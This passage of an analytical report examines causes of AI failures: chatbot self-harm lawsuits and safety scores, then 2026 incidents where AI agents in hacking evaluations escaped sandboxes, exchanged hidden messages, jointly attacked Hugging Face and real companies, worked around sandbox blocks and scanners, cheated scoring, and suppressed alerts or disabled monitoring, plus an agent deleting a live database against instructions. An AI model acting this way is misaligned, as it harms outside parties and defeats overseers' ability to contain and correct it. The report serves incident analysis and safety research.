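A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case or pause it while the state cases continue.

Eight state attorneys general took a different approach in suits filed on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that the products' sycophancy and imitated emotion make users dependent. Bernard and Hendrix list the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share outside lawyers, and their complaints have much of the same text, but each sued in its own courts. Florida had sued in June.

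A state that sues over false claims of safety must compare what OpenAI told the public with the facts, but it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It will probably seek OpenAI's internal test results for that comparison, and these could also show when the company learned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations.

### What the later fixes achieved

OpenAI acted quickly once the first suit was public. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and announced that sensitive conversations would go to models that reason before answering. The parental controls arrived in September. On 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model after work with more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that a grading program judged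 safe on deliberately difficult tests:

| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

The largest gains were on the last two tests, which did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models did badly, so low starting scores were to be expected. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm also found 52% fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

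The next large change came in May 2026, when OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up within a single conversation.

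In tests of long single conversations, these updates raised the rate of safe replies by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. In tests across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the rate rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

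OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but the reported increases limit how high they could have been. If 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most 66.7%, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the starting rate for suicide and self-harm across separate chats was at most 72%. More than a quarter of replies in those difficult tests were therefore still unsafe before the update, several months after OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The tests differ, since the newer ones were built around risk that becomes clear only gradually, but the contrast shows how much a reliability figure depends on which conversations are tested.

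Progress has also not been steady. OpenAI reports scores on its standard self-harm test of 83.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 93.6% for GPT-5.2, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and 87.8% for GPT-5.5. The failure rate nearly doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 6.4% to 12.2%. The company warns that scores vary somewhat, and it tests the models without the safeguards that ChatGPT adds outside them. Even so, the decline suggests that engineers had not solved the problem.

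### Whether the fixes were available earlier

A fix that works in 2026 may have depended on knowledge or models that did not exist in 2024, so each fix has to be assessed separately. Parental controls are ordinary software and did not require a better language model. OpenAI introduced them within about a month of being sued, and it could have offered them when it launched GPT-4o.

A few clinicians and engineers could have written 100 long test conversations in 2024. By then, Microsoft had publicly listed session limits as a defence against "conversational drift".

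Better training is a harder case because the October 2025 update started from GPT-5, which already handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. The same methods might have achieved less on the older model. Safety summaries depend on a model that can pick out the important warning signs without inventing any, and even the 2026 version did not score perfectly for accuracy. OpenAI could test whether an older model was capable of this by having one from 2024 summarize the same conversations. Without such a test, the success of the summaries shows that the problem can be reduced, but not that OpenAI could have reduced it as much before Adam Raine died.

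### What it costs to intervene

Danger is rare among so many users, which complicates the simplest remedy of acting whenever a program detects it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so if the share was unchanged, about 1.35 million people had such conversations each week.

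Suppose a program catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so 88% of its alarms would be false. Among 900 million users, it would raise about 10 million alarms a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. A rule that required repeated high scores over several weeks would produce far fewer alarms, but it would miss people whose crisis develops in one night. The alleged pattern in Adam's messages would have met that rule.

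Alerting others also reduces users' privacy. People tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. If they learn that it may call the police or their parents, some will stop mentioning suicide, and then they won't be referred to a hotline either. Alerts that go to a person the user has chosen avoid part of this problem. By February 2026 OpenAI was preparing such a feature for adults, and it said parents who used its controls already received safety notifications about their teenagers. The Raines' lawyers had objected that the controls were optional and easy to bypass.

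Ending a conversation can also do harm, because a person in crisis may take it as another rejection. This concern is the argument for OpenAI's rule against quitting. But the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, which is narrower than ending them at any mention of suicide. Someone who needs comfort loses little if the chatbot refuses to discuss methods. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a milder measure, in which ChatGPT would respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

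### Classification

The weakening of the safeguards was foreseeable, because Microsoft had described a similar drift in 2023 and OpenAI knew that suicidal people used ChatGPT. It is uncertain whether the deaths were preventable. The labels below classify the failure of the safeguards, not the cause of any person's death.

There is moderate evidence that the drift itself was a **known but unsolved problem**. Later models still failed difficult tests after OpenAI had trained specifically against it, but Microsoft's description concerned tone and confusion and did not mention advice about self-harm.

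Moderate evidence suggests that the lack of long-conversation tests was a **skipped practice**. OpenAI's documents show that it created its main long-conversation tests after the first lawsuit, although creating them required no new knowledge. The company may have had earlier tests that it did not publish. The lack of these tests is the best candidate for a root cause, because testing the product as people used it would also have revealed other faults that build up slowly.

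The outside measures differ:

- Leaving out parental controls was a **skipped practice**. The evidence that OpenAI could have offered them earlier is strong, but the evidence that they would have prevented harm is weak. Three of the five people whose deaths the San Francisco motion describes were adults.
- The lack of session limits may have been a **skipped practice**, but the evidence is weak, because Microsoft never published how well its limit worked. A general limit would also have disrupted harmless long tasks. A limit that applied only after repeated signs of danger would have cost much less.
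- The decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police was a **deliberate choice**. The evidence is strong, since OpenAI announced the policy and gave privacy as its reason, which many people would accept.
- The lack of milder alerts or human review for users at risk may have been a **skipped practice**. The evidence is weak, because nobody has published how much these measures would have reduced harm on a service of this size.

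The published rules are strong evidence that the instruction not to quit conversations about suicide was also a deliberate choice. The evidence that this instruction caused the dangerous replies is weak, because the same rules prohibited them.

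## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In the chatbot cases, someone had usually described a similar failure before the harm occurred. The 2026 break-ins are harder to trace to skipped known practices, because some of what the agents did surprised specialists. No user asked them to attack a real company. Developers were testing how well their models could hack, in exercises that should have stayed inside a closed test environment, and the agents attacked systems outside it.

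In the best-documented cases, the developer's precautions failed, for example because nobody had checked that the environment was closed. The models also behaved in ways their developers did not want, such as organising themselves into groups or discounting signs that a target was real. The precautions and the behaviour need separate labels because a developer can know how to secure a network without knowing why its agents form groups.

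### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to obtain a secret string from a target program by exploiting one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out attacks, to measure the models' full ability.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what followed. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A few agents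 acted as coordinators and assigned work to the rest. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group.

Many of the agents were given an impossible exercise, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not reveal the secret string. They soon worked out the string another way, but expected the scoring program to reject it for that reason. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had found the string.

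OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved exercise was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the messages for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, although agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

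METR's evidence is unusually direct, but it has gaps. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information, though METR says it notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and caught it making errors. The Decoder reports that METR wants root cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The OpenAI investigation did not cover that question, so the public has only the company's own answer.

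OpenAI says training probably made things worse. In one training run that contributed to the main model, elaborate cheating became more common and was sometimes rewarded. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI had wanted similar traits. CyberScoop quotes the company describing the model as trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

### What OpenAI had seen before it resumed the tests

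The attack was not the first time that OpenAI's agents had left their limits. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file | No response reported |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
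| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | Staff closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | Staff had finished the repairs | OpenAI resumed the hacking evaluations |
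| 10–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

The most important decision date is 7 July. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents from separate tests exchange messages, reach the internet and take over an internal service. Staff had identified an agent message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had one. Staff therefore had the relevant information, even if it had not reached the people deciding whether to resume.

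Resuming did not seem reckless, since staff had repaired the flaws they had found and OpenAI had tested the sandbox. Within two days the agents escaped again through previously undiscovered flaws. But a second escape so soon after the first should not have surprised anyone who knew the whole history.

OpenAI also skipped a precaution it already had. It monitored many training runs with programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but it did not use them on these evaluations. In a later test, OpenAI found that such a monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test used the August version of the monitor, so the July version might have done worse.

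OpenAI switched off the filters because a filter that blocks attacks lowers a model's score on a hacking test. A monitor that only reads and reports doesn't change the score, so OpenAI could have kept the monitor on and still measured the models' full ability.

An alarm went off on 27 June, but nobody stopped the run. OpenAI has since told staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI could have adopted this rule in May without any research.

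McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post about the Anthropic break-ins, that containment matters more in these incidents than the attacker does, and that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. McKerchar writes for Sophos, which sells security products, but OpenAI's technical report partly supports the point. Before July, many of OpenAI's supposedly separate test environments shared one login to the same internal service. OpenAI now lists isolation and giving each program only the access it needs among the "core security fundamentals".

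### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published an assessment of how the models had behaved:

- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.
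- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abandon its exercise.

All four models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. TechSpot attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. A short program that tried to reach an outside address before each run would have revealed the mistake in seconds. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It noticed none of them at the time, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months.

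In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with reckless pursuit of the task. The revised account is more credible than the first because it makes Anthropic's own model look worse.

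The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

Ordinary testing would probably not have found this behaviour. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including at least one. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. When it built an exercise that resembled the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

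Isolation would not prevent every such incident, because some tests require internet access. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access for one such test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. Google's Gemini models hacked three companies in May 2026, according to Millar.

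### What researchers had published by July 2026

Researchers had long known about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Ten years earlier, OpenAI itself had described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled the course collecting points and never finished the race. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), published two months before the attack, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, and deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 incidents. An engineer who had read that report would have expected some agents given impossible exercises to cheat.

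Anthropic had also reported reckless behavior by its models before the break-ins. One model had searched for users' passwords and keys without permission, and another had found excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise. Anthropic concluded that the break-ins were more severe but not a new kind of failure.

Researchers knew much less about coordination between agents. By 2025 they had warned of collusion, but only in general terms. One of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was surprising. Because hindsight bias makes events seem more predictable than they were, a specialist's surprise is fairly good evidence that few people expected an attack like this.

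Four months after the attack, Vaid (2026) published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads between them. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so honest code failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

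Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

Vaid's networks of 256 agents are the closest match to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents in them saw what their neighbours did without any sign that it was officially approved. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. OpenAI's agents joined in far more readily than Vaid's, perhaps because many had impossible exercises and the coordinators pressured them.

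The evidence for this effect is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem. The effect also did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Copying is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid cites three other studies from 2026 that had found cheating spreading between agents. If any of them appeared before July, this spread was already known when OpenAI resumed its tests. In Vaid's own tests, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%. OpenAI had released that model in April 2025, so a researcher could have run the experiment more than a year before the attack. It required no new technique, only the idea of testing agents together. That idea seems more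 obvious now than it would have then, though OpenAI was already training agents to work together.

### Catching a failure that nobody predicted

On 20 July, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how another model misbehaved when a limited number of staff used it under monitoring. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach the next day (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

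During one test, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub. The model's sandbox blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then posted on GitHub. In another case, the model worked around a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed this kind of behaviour.

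OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. In replays of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

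The damage was small. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method. OpenAI also chose which examples to publish, but this one still shows how a known practice can limit the damage from an unknown failure. Staff only had to limit who used the model, watch what it did, and be able to stop it, without having to predict that it would post on GitHub.

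These safeguards limit what a model can do, whatever its reasons, so they can work against dangerous behaviour that nobody has described. Suppose such behaviour occurs in one test run in 50. If the isolation fails 10% of the time and a monitor misses 20% of the escapes, the behaviour goes both uncontained and unnoticed in one run in 2,500.

The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If agents that can escape are also good at evading the monitor, so that it misses 80% of escapes, the figure rises to one run in 625. Some evidence supports this concern. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably in tests. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used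 internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Containment makes it harder to attribute an incident to either missing knowledge or skipped practices, because both can be necessary for it to happen. The attack on Hugging Face might not have happened if anyone had known how to train agents that never cheat, or if someone had turned on the monitor. People who want more research and people who want companies to apply what they already know can both correctly cite the attack as support.

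Not knowing how a model might behave is also a weaker excuse when a general safeguard exists. OpenAI wrote in its July account that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. A developer that believes this has a reason to contain its models even when it can't predict what they will do.

Critics could stretch this argument to explain every incident, since stricter isolation is always possible. The comparison that rules out "never release it" as a skipped practice therefore applies here too. A hacking exercise loses nothing if somebody checks the connection or runs a monitor. An agent that books travel or fixes customers' software would lose most of its value if it couldn't reach outside systems, so its developer depends more on the model behaving well. This doesn't settle whether containment would hold against much stronger models.

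### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state argues that OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). Bonta also blamed a culture that puts growth and speed above safety. A public-interest law group had already sued, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

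OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports the company published and the safeguards it strengthened after the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

This reply is weak on foreseeability, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. The spokesperson may have meant that the other labs found it later, when they searched their own records, which would help OpenAI more. Either way, the reply is about how models behave. Much of California's case is about monitoring and control, and OpenAI's own timeline supports the state on those points.

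California's claim is too broad, however. After the events of May and June, a competent developer that knew what OpenAI's staff had seen would have expected agents to try to leave the sandbox again. There is much weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of them organising an attack on another company.

California also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many came before July or how serious they were. The decision to resume would look much worse if 20 serious escapes had happened before 7 July, but only slightly worse if all 80 were minor and found in a later search. The dates may come out during the lawsuit.

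### Classification

There is strong evidence that the cheating by OpenAI's agents was a **known but unsolved problem**. Researchers had described this kind of cheating for years, and developers had tried but failed to eliminate it.

The messages between agents were probably an **unknown failure mode** when they began in May, but they were a known problem by 7 July, because OpenAI's staff had seen them by then. Their growth into a joint attack by about 700 agents is the best candidate for an unknown failure mode in the five groups of cases. The evidence for this is moderate, because a specialist was surprised and no earlier public description is known, but OpenAI may have unreleased internal warnings.

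OpenAI **skipped known practices** by leaving the reasoning monitor off and by keeping the agents on a shared service after they had misused it. The evidence for this is moderate, since it comes mainly from OpenAI's own later account, though that account damages the company. The root cause was the lack of a rule requiring staff to stop a run when agents left their limits, since such a rule would have ended the run in June and would stop similar ones. The impossible exercises also contributed. Strong evidence shows that OpenAI's training for persistence was a **deliberate choice**, but nothing suggests that the company wanted an attack.

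The root cause of Anthropic's four incidents was a **skipped practice**, the failure to check the internet connection. The evidence for this is moderate because it comes from Anthropic's account, which METR has agreed to investigate independently. The biased reasoning and recklessness were a **known but unsolved problem**, also with moderate evidence. That label is least certain for the January incident, which happened before much of the evidence was published. Much less is public about the Meta and Google cases, so any label for them would be a guess.

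## Coding the causes of many incidents at once

Five groups of well-documented incidents cannot show how often AI failures come from missing knowledge and how often from skipped practices, but public databases hold thousands more incidents. In causal coding, people or programs follow written rules to assign each incident to categories of cause, then count the results. The existing databases do some of this, but none of their schemes covers what the developer knew or which measures it left unused.

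### What the main collections record

According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Editors had added 148 of these incidents in the previous three months. Of those 148, 27 involved scams and impersonation, the largest group, and 11 concerned AI agents and cybersecurity. In a scam that uses a cloned voice, the scammer makes the most important decision, so a coder first has to specify whose decision is under review.

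The database hosts several coding schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), the scheme closest to a search for causes. GMF is designed for news reports with few technical details. The annotator finds the system's purpose in the report, looks up earlier incidents with the same purpose, infers how engineers probably built the system, and then infers why it failed. This method uses expert knowledge well, but an early wrong guess can spread because later annotators see it when they look up similar incidents.

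GMF labels are either "known" or "potential". "Known" means the annotator is almost certain that the failure contributed to the incident, whether or not the developer had heard of it beforehand. In the first 41 incidents, experts marked 49% of their labels as known and 51% as potential. The most common known failure on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. It roughly means that a system coped badly with situations unlike its training data. The label would apply whether the developer skipped an obvious test or met a problem nobody had described.

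Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed a scheme for classifying harms. Its coders record details such as whether a harm was tangible (an injury or a financial loss, for example). They also judge whether the harm might have been avoided if the technology had acted differently, answering yes, no or maybe in the AI Incident Database. Accident investigators use the same counterfactual test, but CSET applies it to the technology rather than to the developer's decisions.

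Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run two projects with similar names. The AI Risk Repository lists risks described in papers and frameworks, many of which have never caused an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues report that it has more than 1,600 entries. The AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify real events from the AI Incident Database. The two projects count different things, so their totals should not be added together. The repository could help a coder find out whether somebody had described a failure before it happened.

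MIT's causal taxonomy, which both projects use, has three parts. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the results for 988 incidents:

| Part | What it records | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether an AI system or a person was the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
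| Timing | Whether the harm arose before or after the system reached users | After 958, before 22, other 8 |

"Intentional" includes cases where a fraudster meant to deceive a victim, so the 416 incidents were not all deliberate choices by developers. "After" refers to when the problem arose, so it includes a chatbot that failed in use because its developer skipped a release test. The 97% in that group therefore doesn't show that testing before release was adequate.

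The largest collection is the OECD's news monitor, with about 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026. That total includes events that have not harmed anyone, so it is not comparable with the AI Incident Database's. A program sorts each event into categories such as incident, hazard or unrelated news and gives its reasons, which cover harm but not what a developer could have done. In one OECD example, it classed the development of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred.

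*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest collection, which covers only AI agents and similar systems. It has 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026, the number left after 115 duplicates were merged from 602 candidates. Every record needs a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. Coders write "unknown" where the source lacks information, instead of assuming that a safeguard was absent. For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not establish how the system's controls performed. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

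### One incident under two schemes

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous and the data loss as real harm. The other entries below follow from the two schemes' definitions.

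| Question | MIT causal taxonomy | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | AI | The agent |
| Did anyone intend the harm? | Unintentional | No attacker involved |
| When did it happen? | After release | Disclosed in 2025 |
| How independent was the agent? | No field | Semi-autonomous |
| Was there real harm? | No field | Yes |
| Had anyone described this failure before? | No field | No field |
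| Did the developer skip an available measure? | No field | No field |

The registry comes closer to answering the last question because it has fields for safeguards and for whether the agent got past them. But those fields don't record safeguards that nobody installed. To judge the Replit case, a coder would want to know whether the agent could have worked on a copy of the database, and whether anyone at Replit had considered requiring this. A coder could fill in every field of both schemes correctly without answering either question.

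Official reporting forms may not show whether a developer already knew about a problem. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft form has questions about what went wrong and the likely cause. The OECD's proposed form separates direct causes from contributing factors and has categories such as human error and misuse. A developer could complete either form truthfully without mentioning that its staff had seen the same failure a month earlier.

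### Studies that come closest

Three studies have used these collections to examine responsibility, foresight and remedies.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines how companies and others responded to 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the companies responsible. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded what victims, legislators or other people had said. Only five were official statements by a developer or by the organisation using the system, and these promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would change.

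Whether the responsible company was easy to identify also made surprisingly little difference to whether an incident had a tagged response. One organisation had both built and run the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. The detailed accounts that OpenAI published about GPT-4o's sycophancy and the Hugging Face attack are therefore unusual, and a coder will rarely find anything similar for an ordinary incident.

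Richards and colleagues point to one exception, a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its author used the public record to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. This was possible because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

The second study comes closest to asking whether anyone had described a failure beforehand. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected about 460,000 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The researchers compared the risks in the cards with those in MIT's repository and with 869 real incidents:

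| Type of risk or harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risk lists | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Faults and limits of the system itself | 37% | not given | 24% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | not given | 27% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, but a risk can be known even if it makes up a small share of mentions. Malicious use accounts for 4% of the 37,401 risk mentions in the cards, counting copies, which is still about 1,500 mentions. The comparison also covers whole categories of risk and ignores dates, and a card from 2024 cannot show what a different company knew before an incident in 2019.

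Many descriptions in the cards are too general for a failure to count as known under a stricter standard. For example, one developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", but an engineer could not turn that warning into a test for a particular kind of fraud.

Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label the responses to AI incidents that they had found in news articles. It assigned 23,994 labels of 32 kinds. About 40% of the labels were for kinds of response that MIT's catalogue of measures had lacked, such as lawsuits, withdrawn features and denials of responsibility. But responses after an incident do not show that the company had a reason to act earlier. They also counted by article, so an incident that many newspapers covered can count many times.

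### A codebook for known and skipped measures

A codebook is the set of written rules that coders follow. A codebook that could separate missing knowledge from skipped practices needs only a few fields, based on the questions an investigator would ask about a single case. The right-hand column shows the entries for OpenAI's missing sycophancy test.

| Field | Allowed answers | GPT-4o update, 2025 |
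|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who decided, and on what date; cannot tell | OpenAI, 24 April 2025 |
| Prior description | By the developer; in published work; both; neither; cannot tell | Both |
| Available measure | Yes; none known; too costly; cannot tell | Yes, a release test for sycophancy |
| Use of the measure | Used properly; used in part; not used; overridden; cannot tell | Not used |
| Behaviour wanted | Yes; no; cannot tell | No |
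| Evidence grade | Strong; moderate; weak | Strong |

A rule then determines the label from the answers, in this case "skipped practice". Coders should not choose the label first, because they might then read the documents in a way that supports it. An incident can have several causes, so each cause should have its own set of answers.

To keep "neither" distinct from "cannot tell", a coder should enter "neither" only after searching the research literature and the developer's own publications up to the decision date, and should record where they looked. Even then, "neither" means only that the coder found no public description, and an internal warning may exist. Kumar and colleagues give so few facts about the Replit deletion that a coder would enter "cannot tell" for both prior description and available measures.

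Hindsight bias is easier to reduce with incidents from databases than with famous cases. Most of the database incidents are obscure, so coders could judge the files from several releases without recognising the one that failed.

Many "cannot tell" answers would make the results less certain. Suppose coders examine 200 causes and find 50 skipped practices, 30 cases of missing knowledge and 120 that they cannot classify. Skipped practices make up 62.5% of the classified causes, but their share of all 200 could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the unclassified causes were skipped practices, to 85%, if all of them were. Publishing only the 62.5% would be misleading, because developers may be most secretive about the cases that make them look worst.

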